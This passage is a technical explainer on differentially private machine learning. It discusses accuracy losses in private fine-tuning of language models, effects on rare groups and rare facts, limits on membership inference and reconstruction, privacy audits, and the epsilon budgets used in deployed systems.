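| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.795 | 0.483 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.872 | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.789 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.806 | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.720 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.599 | 0.377 | 0.367 | 0.363 |

*MNLI accuracy, averaged over three runs, from Noor and colleagues.*

Training LLaMA with DP at epsilon 8 lowered its accuracy by 31 points, and reducing epsilon from 8 to 3 lowered it by only two more. For all four models, the first drop was between about 9 and 16 times as large as the second. On an easier task, sorting news articles into four topics, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 0.901 without DP to 0.771 at epsilon 8 and 0.753 at epsilon 3.

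The loss of accuracy comes from the noise, not from clipping. In a separate experiment with identical settings, Noor and colleagues also trained each model with clipping but no noise. LLaMA's MNLI accuracy was 0.807 with clipping alone, slightly higher than the 0.788 it reached without clipping or noise. Adding noise for an epsilon of 5 lowered it to 0.474.

Accuracy is flat between epsilon 3 and 8 because the noise falls by only about a quarter. For a single release, Gaussian noise is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so moving from 3 to 8 would remove more than 60% of it. But in training with small random batches, when the noise multiplier is below 1, a large rise in epsilon allows only a small cut in noise. The identical-settings experiment used batches of 64 from about 83,000 examples, for three passes. With these settings, a standard accounting method gives a noise multiplier of roughly 0.58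 at epsilon 3 and 0.44 at epsilon 8.

Both amounts of noise are very large for such a small batch. LoRA adds about 11 million trainable parameters to LLaMA in this set-up, so the noise on the average gradient is about 30 times C at epsilon 3 and 23 times C at epsilon 8, compared with 0.04 times C for VaultGemma. The gradient is weak compared with the noise at both epsilons, and only removing the noise entirely changes that. A much larger batch would probably have reduced the loss at all three epsilons.

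The choice of settings and starting model affected scores more than epsilon did here. At epsilon 5, Gemma-3-1B scored 0.580 when all models used the same settings and 0.724 when settings were chosen for each model separately. That is a difference of 14 points, compared with one point between epsilon 3 and epsilon 8. Gemma-3-1B also beat LLaMA by about 25 points at every epsilon, although they were nearly level without DP.

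Flat stretches like this are common in fine-tuning but not universal. For the pretrained network on EyePACS, AUC rose by ten points between epsilon 1 and 3 but by less than two between 3 and 8. In training from scratch on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 25 points between epsilon 1 and 8, and removing DP would add only about 14 more. Where the curve is flat, a data holder gets a much stronger privacy guarantee by choosing the smaller epsilon. Going from 8 to 3 lowers the factor e^ε from about 3,000 to 20, and with that change these language models lost between one and two points.

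### The privacy cost of tuning

DP-SGD needs more careful tuning than ordinary training because the usual default settings can be far from the best. Trial runs on the private data use some of the privacy budget, but the epsilons published alongside accuracy results often leave this out. De and colleagues state that they searched thoroughly for good settings on the same dataset and did not count the privacy loss from that search, so their epsilons cover only the final run.

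Leaving the search out of the privacy accounting can greatly overstate the accuracy possible at a given epsilon. Suppose an analyst has a total epsilon of 8 for CIFAR-10 and tries eight settings, one run each. Under basic composition, each run may use an epsilon of 1, where De and colleagues report an accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 81.4% at an epsilon of 8. The analyst can do better by drawing the number of runs at random from a suitable distribution and releasing only the best run. The total epsilon under pure DP is then at most three times that of one run, and similar bounds exist for DP-SGD. With a factor of three, each run could use an epsilon of about 2.7, where accuracy is between 66% and 71%. Counting the search would still lower accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

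An analyst can avoid the privacy loss from tuning by using a method that works without it. Hudişteanu and colleagues used a clipping length of 1 and the standard settings of the optimiser Adam throughout. They reached 38.1% accuracy on ImageNet, one percentage point below a record that relied on an extensive search. Their result might well be the higher one if the search had to fit into the same epsilon. An analyst can also choose the model size, batch size and number of steps from scaling laws fitted to public data.

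Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one. An existing method for doing this in ordinary training fails under DP because the effect of the noise on a layer grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the effect of the clipped gradient does not. The useful signal is therefore a smaller part of each update in a wider model, and the learning rate that suited the small model no longer fits.

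They solve this by adding more noise when training the small model, which keeps the ratio of noise to signal the same in both models. A model one-sixteenth as wide needs about four times the noise. The sizes of the input and output layers usually stay fixed, so for those layers they adjust the clipping instead. On image classifiers and a GPT-2 language model, the transferred learning rates did as well as individually tuned ones or better, with much less computation. Trials on the private data still use some of the privacy budget, but because of the extra noise, each trial uses less than a full-size run at the final noise level.

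## Which predictions lose the most accuracy

Predictions for cases that are rare in the training data can lose much more accuracy than the average shows. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. Training with DP at an epsilon of 6.23 lowered accuracy from 99% to 98% on the common digits, but from 97% to 77% on the 8s. In data with the same mix, average accuracy would fall by only about 1.2 points because fewer than 1% of the digits are 8s.

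### How clipping and noise affect small groups

An average batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. After clipping, the 8s together could contribute at most about a twelfth as much to an update as another digit, but the noise was just as large for them. Without clipping, the network's bigger errors on images it has not yet learned produce longer gradients, which partly make up for a digit having few images. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient length was about 12 for the 8s and below 3 for the other digits.

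Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%. Without noise, the small clipped updates from the 8s still add up over many steps, and without clipping, their gradients are still large compared with the noise. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for the 8s was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, ten times that of the common digits. The network was far from fitting the 8s, and training for longer did not close the gap.

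Clipping can bias a model against a minority even without noise, as Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*. Suppose 60 records have the value 0 and 40 have the value 1, and gradient descent estimates their mean. Each record's gradient pulls the estimate towards that record's value in proportion to the distance between them, and the pulls balance at 0.4. If clipping limits every pull to 0.1, they balance at 0.067. Adaptive clipping, which adjusts the limit during training to suit typical gradients, can make this worse. As the estimate approaches 0, most gradients shrink and the limit shrinks with them, until the estimate reaches 0 and the 40 records with the value 1 have no effect.

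### Why rare cases may need memorising

At small epsilons, every DP algorithm can lose accuracy on rare cases, including those that don't use clipping. Suppose only one patient in the clinic's records has a certain combination of illnesses. If nothing else in the data helps, the model can predict well for the next such patient only by memorising that one record. DP limits memorisation, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures by how much more likely a model is to give a record's correct label when the record is in the training data than when it is not.

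Memorising a unique record in a training set of n records improves accuracy if the record comes from a group that makes up around 1/n of the population, because more such cases will arrive. It doesn't help if the record is a one-off. A learner can't tell the two apart from a single record, so it has to memorise both kinds. How much this matters depends on how many rare groups there are. Feldman considers 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 groups, where the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only one from their group. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that does not fit these records has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

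If the other records give no clue to a unique record's label, a differentially private learner picks the correct label out of ten with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. When δ is negligible, this limit is 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1. For a group with several records, the exponent is ε times the number of records, so at ε = 0.1 the limit stays below 100% for groups of up to 23.

| Records | Groups | Lowest possible error | Extra error at epsilon 1.8 |
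|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

*Feldman's figures for ten labels. The extra error is a lower bound.*

If the first two rows describe a majority and a minority in one dataset, the minority loses more than twice as many points of accuracy as the majority. But the majority's error grows more in relative terms, nearly doubling while the minority's rises by about a third.

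The theory assumes that a group's label is hard to predict from other groups, which is often untrue. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. Public pretraining should also reduce the need to memorise, because the model has already learned many rare cases. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) presents evidence that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features, so the accuracy loss may extend beyond the rare groups.

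With ten labels, Feldman's limit exceeds 100% once epsilon is above 2.3, so it cannot explain the 20-point loss on the 8s at epsilon 6.23. That loss comes from the training method, and a better method might reduce it.

### Group size is not the only cause

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones. They also found them, at epsilons of 3.87 and 8.99, in a classifier that labeled tweets as positive or negative and was trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. But a private model that classified nature photographs at an epsilon of 4.67 still did well on reptiles, one of the rarer classes.

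*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives error bounds for each group and attributes the differences between groups to how strong each group's distinguishing features are, how much clipping shortens its gradients, and how many examples it has. A group can therefore lose more accuracy than others even when all groups are the same size.

Poor tuning is another possible cause. In 2023, Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that DP need not widen accuracy gaps between groups if researchers tune the training settings for the private model instead of reusing those of the non-private one. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six datasets at an epsilon of 5. With reused settings, DP significantly widened the accuracy gap between two groups on four of the six. Tuning for DP raised overall accuracy on all six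 datasets, but it narrowed the gap on only three and removed the effect of DP on the gap on one.

Whether DP widened the gap between groups also depended on the metric. On census data about income, DP widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. On employment data, it widened the gap between people with and without impaired vision in AUC but not in accuracy. The results can differ because only accuracy depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction.

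Private settings with higher overall accuracy usually had smaller gaps between groups as well, so an analyst who tunes for accuracy rarely has to accept less equal results. However, a smaller gap does not always mean better predictions. Demelius and colleagues note that very strong privacy can narrow a gap by making predictions close to random for everyone.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the losses by setting a minimum for the limit in adaptive clipping. They tested this on digits with few 8s and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs with equally sized classes, some of which are easy to confuse, such as shirts, coats and pullovers. Accuracy on the worst class was more than 10 points higher than with ordinary adaptive clipping and 5 points higher than with a well-tuned constant limit. The benefit was less consistent at very small epsilons. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on the worst class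 sometimes fell as epsilon rose, so weakening the privacy guarantee does not reliably help that class.

Algorithms designed to make predictions fairer do not fully solve the problem either. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) combines several of them with DP at epsilons of 1, 10 and 50. Accuracy remained acceptable for most subgroups, but for some the models learned almost nothing.

### Rare facts in language models

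A fact that appears in only a few documents is also a rare case, and a language model that has not learned it may state something false instead. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Krithika Ramesh and three colleagues studied this with GPT-J 6B, a six-billion-parameter model with no training data from after 2020. They fine-tuned it on newer Wikipedia articles, 124 about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 others. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens.

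Each fine-tuned model then wrote articles given only their titles. A second language model split the text into claims and checked each against the real article.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP, but not on the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 |

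*Average share of claims that the real article supports, in per cent.*

DP lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 6.1 points, which was most or all of what fine-tuning had added. On AI topics, fine-tuning without DP raised accuracy by 4.8 points over the original model. The gain fell to 0.9 points at epsilon 16, and at epsilon 8 the model scored 1.3 points below the original, though that difference may be chance. On science topics, fine-tuning gained 4.0 points without DP and about 1.5 with it.

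The last row of the table is arguably a fairer baseline, because that model was trained to write articles without the new facts in its training data. Against that baseline, the model at epsilon 16 kept about half of the gain on AI topics, and the model at epsilon 8 kept less than a fifth.

All of these differences between private and non-private fine-tuning were statistically significant when the researchers treated each generated article as a separate observation. Because articles on the same topic are not independent, the researchers also compared the lowest-scoring article on each topic. The differences remained significant except on AI topics at epsilon 16 (p = 0.079).

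Five computer science graduate students also rated claims that the non-private model and the model at epsilon 16 made about AI topics. The researchers picked 15 topics on which both models had automatic scores of at least 50% and 15 on which both scored lower. In the higher-scoring group, the average truth rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 without DP and 0.43 with it. The source supported 54% of the claims without DP and 32% with it. In the lower-scoring group, the average truth rating was almost the same, at 0.18 without DP and 0.17 with it, but the share of supported claims fell from 19% to 9%. The automatic check agreed only weakly to moderately with the students, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

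### Why the private models made more false claims

Fine-tuning with DP reduced accuracy only on facts introduced during fine-tuning. On older topics from GPT-J's original training data, the share of supported claims was 30.4% without DP, 29.5% at epsilon 16 and 30.6% at epsilon 8.

When predicting the next word, the private models spread their probability over more candidates, and more so at the smaller epsilon. Raising a model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, also spreads the probability but keeps the candidates in the same order. DP changed the order too, more on new articles than on old ones, so a wrong word could become the model's first choice. Both private models repeatedly described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, as a video game.

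Ramesh and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler model that only counts which word follows which. There were 25,000 possible statements, of which 2,000 were true. Adding Laplace noise to the counts gave some weight to word pairs that had never occurred, and the share of false statements rose steadily as the noise increased.

One experiment tested how often a fact must appear before a model learns it by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least one half. Without noise, one appearance per pass was enough. At epsilon 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at epsilon 13 or below the model did not learn even the facts that appeared that often, or 900 times in total. A version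 of GPT-2 that started from random weights needed 30 appearances per pass at an epsilon of 1,311 and learned nothing at smaller epsilons.

These thresholds probably do not carry over to larger training runs. The facts made up only 580 sentences per pass, in batches of 64, so the noise was very large relative to the gradients. DP also allows a model to learn the repeated facts. If the privacy unit is one sentence, a fact that appears in 60 sentences is protected only at 60 times the stated epsilon. With a larger dataset and larger batches, a model could well learn such facts at the same stated epsilon.

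VaultGemma had both, yet its share of supported claims was still about 5 to 11 points lower than those of the non-private Gemma models.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (epsilon 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

*Average share of supported claims in per cent, from the same study.*

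VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on science topics, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included these articles and GPT-2 is too old to have seen them. The Gemma models are harder to compare with VaultGemma because Gemma 2 used the same mix of training data but has twice as many parameters, while Gemma 3 is the same size but used different data. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical model without differential privacy.

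### Choosing a measure of usefulness

Studies of private language models often report perplexity, which measures how surprising the words of a text are to a model on average. Lower perplexity is better, but it is a poor guide to whether a text is true, because false sentences can be as fluent as true ones. On science topics, articles written at epsilon 16 often had lower perplexity than those written without DP, even though a smaller share of their claims was supported.

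Perplexity on real text can also fail to show the problem, because few words in a passage convey its facts. Suppose 5 tokens out of 100 convey facts, and DP lowers the probability that the model gives each of them from 50% to 10%. Perplexity rises by only about 8%. If the probability of each of the other 95 tokens rises by 9%, perplexity does not rise at all. Scaling laws for private training also predict an average over all tokens, so a model can reach its predicted loss and still do badly on rare facts.

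A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records should check the claims in the summaries, and one that wants a diagnostic model should measure accuracy separately for each group of patients. Both should include the original model, before any private training, in the comparison to see how much the private data added. Small groups need extra test cases because, with only 100 patients, a measured accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about four percentage points, too large to detect a loss of two or three.

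## What a given epsilon protects against in practice

In return for the lost accuracy, DP limits what an attacker can learn about any one person. In a membership-inference attack, the attacker tries to learn the most basic fact, which is whether a dataset includes that person. Membership itself can be sensitive. If the clinic trains a model only on heart failure patients, anyone who discovers that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

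### Guessing who is in the data

DP holds even against an attacker who knows the algorithm and every record except the target's. Under pure DP, the output can multiply this attacker's odds that the target is in the data by at most e^ε. If the odds start even, the attacker's certainty can rise to at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

An attack can also be measured by its error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the data whom the attacker wrongly names as members, and the true-positive rate is the share of members the attacker correctly names. Random guessing makes the two rates equal. Pure DP keeps the true-positive rate at or below e^ε times the false-positive rate (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*).

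| Epsilon | Certainty from even odds | Certainty from a 1 in 1,000 chance | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 98% | 5.2% | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% | 99.97% |

*Upper limits under pure DP, calculated from the definition. With a very small delta they are almost the same, apart from rare failures.*

At epsilon 1, the best possible attack to find out whether a person is in the data is not much better than guessing. At epsilon 8, the privacy guarantee doesn't rule out an almost perfect attack, unless the person was very unlikely to be in the data to begin with.

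### Why one epsilon and delta can mislead

These limits often greatly overstate the privacy risk for neural networks. Training with Gaussian noise satisfies approximate DP at many pairs of epsilon and delta, so a developer who publishes only one pair leaves out the information in the others.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that epsilon and delta alone can overstate the risk to members of the training set. De and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network from scratch at an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. Based on those two values alone, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 10% might identify more than 99.9% of members. The full calculation for the same training run shows that the attacker could identify at most 61%.

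Comparing two systems by one epsilon and delta pair each can also make the less private system look more private. Gaussian noise that gives an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ protects people less than noise that gives an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹.

Gomez and colleagues, whose position paper was accepted for a 2026 conference, propose that developers report Gaussian DP instead. Its single parameter, μ, compares an attack to a simple guessing game. Someone draws one number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of either 0 or μ, and the attacker has to say which mean it was. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as winning this game. The limit on the true-positive rate is then

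Φ( Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x.

| Epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | True positives, from epsilon and delta alone | True positives, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 26% |

*Upper limits at a 1% false-positive rate for the Gaussian mechanism. The values of μ are from Gomez and colleagues, and the rates are calculated from them.*

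The noise is the same in both right-hand columns, and both limits hold against every attack. The limits differ only because the one based on μ is more exact.

Gaussian noise does not cap an attacker's certainty, however, because in rare cases the output is strong evidence of membership. Kulynych and Honkela calculate that at a μ of 1, an attacker who starts from even odds and identifies only the one in a thousand members whose membership is clearest could be right 98% of the time. Partly for this reason, they recommend that anyone who already has a pure-DP target convert it cautiously to μ by dividing epsilon by five, so an epsilon of 1 becomes a μ of 0.2.

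A single μ does not describe every algorithm's privacy well. Gomez and colleagues check the fit by measuring how far the reported limits are from the exact ones. Kulynych reports in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* that the error for the CIFAR-10 network is 0.1% with μ and 21% with the usual (ε,δ) pair. The fit is poor for randomised response, and nobody has a general formula for the exponential mechanism. An algorithm that publishes whole records with probability δ has no finite μ. For DP-SGD, Gomez and colleagues expect a good fit when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's multiplier was 0.614, so its developers would need to check the fit before reporting a μ.

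### Re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction

Data protection guidelines usually focus on attacks other than membership inference. An attacker may try to single out a person with a description that fits only their record, infer one fact about them, or reconstruct their whole record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves one limit that covers all three.

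The limit depends on the baseline, which is the attacker's chance of success without seeing the output. If the algorithm runs without the target's record, the output has no connection to that record, so the attacker succeeds with at most the baseline probability. Including the record can raise that probability only as far as DP allows. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most the best true-positive rate of a membership test whose false-positive rate equals the baseline.

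At a μ of 1, for example, an attacker who would otherwise guess a patient's diagnosis correctly 1% of the time can do so at most 9% of the time. A baseline of 10% can rise to at most 39%, and a baseline of 50% to at most 84%. No baseline can rise by more than 38 percentage points.

Kulynych and colleagues applied the limit to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Under the usual conversion from epsilon, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline, and under an older, more careful method, 73. The new limit is 52 points, which could still raise an attacker's chance of success from 24% to 76%.

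A more exact limit lets a data holder use less noise for the same proved maximum risk. In one experiment, Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts and allowed attackers to gain at most 15 points. Accuracy was 52% when they set the noise by the older method and 70% with the new one. The more accurate model has less noise and so a larger epsilon. Both models meet the 15-point target, but the older method could not prove this for the more accurate one.

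The result depends on the choice of baseline. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by choosing a baseline that assumes the attacker knows unrealistically little.

### How an audit works

The limits so far come from proofs, whereas an audit measures how much a trained model leaks by attacking it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure for language models. The auditor writes a set of artificial records, called canaries, and adds a random half of them to the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary by how much its probability under the model has risen, and guesses that those with high scores were in the training data. The auditor knows which canaries were added, so the error rates are easy to compute.

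The rates convert into a lower bound on epsilon. In the form given in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), it is

ε ≥ ln( (true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate )

with a matching formula for the attacker's "not a member" answers. If 40% of the inserted canaries and 5% of the others score above the cut-off, epsilon is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. A careful auditor replaces both rates with cautious estimates to allow for chance. If the lower bound is still above the epsilon that the developer claims, the claim is false at the stated level of confidence, as *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) sets out. Audits can thus expose programming errors, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses them to test DP software libraries.

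The number of trials limits how high a lower bound on epsilon an audit can prove. Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with a canary and 200 without, and the attack is right every time. With 95% confidence bounds on each of the attack's error rates, the lower bound on epsilon is still only about 4.2. To prove that epsilon is at least 8, even a perfect attack would need about 9,000 models of each kind. Testing thousands of canaries in a single model takes much less compute.

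### Measured leakage and the proved limit

Measured leakage is often far below the proved epsilon. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) audited small image classifiers trained with DP-SGD at a proved epsilon of 10. The attacker could add one image to the training data and see only the final model.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 photographs | MNIST handwritten digits |
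|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Image altered to fool the classifier | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Image built to differ from the training data in an unusual direction | 2.93 | 3.46 |

*Measured epsilon, from Modi and colleagues. They trained 400 models per audit and used shortcuts to make up for the small number, so these are estimates and not strict lower bounds.*

On CIFAR-10, changing the canary raised measured leakage sixfold with the same training method and proved epsilon. Modi and colleagues report that other researchers have measured epsilons within about 30% of the proved value. Some of those researchers let the attacker choose a record's gradient directly, but a 2024 audit came close to the proved value with only a planted image and the final model. The proved epsilon for DP-SGD is therefore not just a result of loose mathematics.

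Some audits test whether an attacker can extract a secret, which is harder than detecting membership. In November 2026, Noor and colleagues planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four language models. Each secret appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker gave the model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the answer.

| Model | Without DP | Clipping but no noise | DP at epsilon 5 |
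|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | never |
| VaultGemma-1B | never | never | never |

*Lowest tested number of repetitions at which the attacker recovered at least half of the secrets, from Noor and colleagues.*

Without DP, an attacker recovered 16% of the secrets that appeared five times in LLaMA's training data and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Clipping alone delayed the leakage in some models, but the attacker still recovered every secret that appeared 50 times from LLaMA. With DP at an epsilon of 5, the attacker recovered none in 9,600 attempts, even when each attempt allowed ten randomly sampled answers. At epsilons of 3 and 8, the attacker also recovered none of the secrets that appeared 1, 10 or 50 times, and a membership test did no better than chance.

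The proof already predicts this result for secrets that appear once. If an attacker has a one in a million chance of guessing a phone number, an epsilon of 5 and a delta of 10⁻⁵ keep the chance of extraction below about 0.02%. But for a number that appears in three training examples, epsilon is effectively 15 and the limit exceeds 100%, so the proof no longer rules out extraction. The protection that Noor and colleagues observed at 5 to 50 repetitions is therefore much stronger than the proof guarantees.

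It is also specific to the attacks they tried. Their experiments without DP show that different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. A membership score that separated planted secrets from unseen ones almost perfectly in some models was nearly useless for predicting which secrets the attacker could extract.

To look for memorised pretraining data, VaultGemma's developers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near copies (those differing by at most 10%). Every earlier Gemma model they tested had a detectable rate of exact and near copies combined. The test, as *VaultGemma* describes it, covers only copying of text, so it does not rule out detecting whether a particular text was in the training data.

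Private pretraining does not protect data that a model sees later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, it revealed 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times.

### The dispute over large epsilons

Some researchers conclude that small epsilons reduce accuracy more than necessary. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview with two researchers from a European health data project, reports that even an epsilon of 100 often limits practical attacks well. In one case it describes, the usual conversion from epsilon gives a risk of 99%, but the true maximum is 26%.

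These are different arguments. The 26% is a proven limit on every attacker, including future ones, and comes from describing the noise more precisely. That argument cannot justify an epsilon of 100, because at a delta of 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise with that epsilon has a μ of about 10.5, which allows an almost perfect attack. The argument for such values is that real attackers are weaker than the one in the proof.

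*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) points out that a real attacker rarely knows all the other records, and that this uncertainty helps hide the target. In the survey of 10,000 people, one answer moves the average about 50 times less than the random choice of respondents does. An attacker who doesn't know the other answers therefore learns almost nothing about one person from the average, even without added noise.

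But an attacker can sometimes cancel out the unknown records. The clinic's two published figures revealed the new patient's outcome even to someone who had never seen the other records, because those records were the same in both. An argument based on what attackers know can fail when the data holder publishes an update or someone else releases related data. The DP guarantee still holds in both cases, though the privacy losses add up if the new release also uses DP.

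Other researchers doubt that attacks will stay as weak as they are. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested models trained with DP against an attack that uses a model's internal values, and concluded that the practical benefits of a large epsilon "cannot be taken for granted". More recently, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a model with so little noise that its μ was in the thousands, which makes the guarantee meaningless. Older kinds of canary showed no worrying leakage, so an auditor using only those would have passed the model. But some of the team's new canaries, which a language model had written with unusually random word choices, did show worrying leakage.

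A measured epsilon can be low because the audit misses leakage. Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD so that it regularly discards the training examples with the most extreme gradients. The proved epsilon stayed at 10, but measured leakage fell to almost zero in many of their audits. They acknowledge that either the new method is more private or existing audits cannot detect its leakage. When they let the attacker control the gradients of 1,100 canaries, the method discarded one group of canaries that had been masking the effect of another. The measured epsilon for all the canaries together then rose from 4.4 to 27.

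An audit can prove that a model leaks or that a claimed guarantee is false, but if it finds neither, it shows only that those particular attacks failed. A proof of differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided that the software is correct and the privacy unit matches what people want to protect. Audits are still the best evidence of how much a realistic attacker would learn, which the proof does not show.

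How much weight to give audits depends partly on whether the data holder can respond to a better attack. A hospital that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, so the proved limit matters most. If the hospital instead keeps the model on its own servers and releases only predictions, it can limit what attackers see, repeat the audit as attacks improve, and withdraw the model if an attack succeeds. It still cannot undo a leak that has already happened.

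## Privacy budgets in deployed systems

Every organisation that releases data or models with DP has to pick an epsilon, and many never explain their choice. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reviews 140 papers, reports and company posts. Of these, 42 describe systems in use, 81 are academic studies and the rest give background. The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic work.

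These medians mix different kinds of guarantee. Khavkin and Toch converted renewing budgets to a daily figure where they could, but left one-off releases such as census tables as they were. A company at the commercial median may use an epsilon of 2.7 on the same user every day, or 81 over 30 days under basic composition, while an epsilon of 5.8 for a one-off release is the total. The academic studies mostly use small, fixed datasets and often test a range of epsilons, from which the survey took the median.

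### The reasons organisations gave

| Reason for the choice | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic studies (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Arbitrary | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Common practice | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Weighing privacy against accuracy | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| A fixed accuracy or privacy requirement | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Law, policy or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

*Number of deployments or studies, from Khavkin and Toch.*

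Common practice is weak support for a privacy budget because the earlier choices may have had no better basis. When Israel's health ministry released synthetic birth records, it aimed for a total budget below 10 and cited past releases as its benchmark. Apple likewise wrote that its values were consistent with those in the research literature, but most studies give no reason for their values.

A company's internal policy can also set epsilon. Microsoft limits each user's total epsilon to 4 over six months. Its researchers tested a method for suggesting email replies at epsilons from 0.5 to 4 and used 3 as their main example. The product launched with an epsilon of 4, the most the policy allowed, and a delta of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻¹⁰.

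Organisations that started from an accuracy requirement reveal more about how much privacy they gave up for it. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes travel statistics for cities, needed an average error of about 3% to be useful, and uses an epsilon of 2 per user per week. The energy company Recurve aimed for an error of 1% in statistics from 4,948 electricity meters, and arrived at an epsilon of 6.8 per meter per day.

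### What each epsilon covers

| System | Epsilon | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browsing statistics, 2014 | 25.63 | One user's reports in a day |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | 34.9 | One user, per analyst per month |
| Microsoft reply suggestions | 4 | One user over six months |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017–2023 | 1 | Up to 30 page views a day |
| Wikipedia page views, 2015–2017 | 1 | Up to 300 page views a day |

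*From Khavkin and Toch.*

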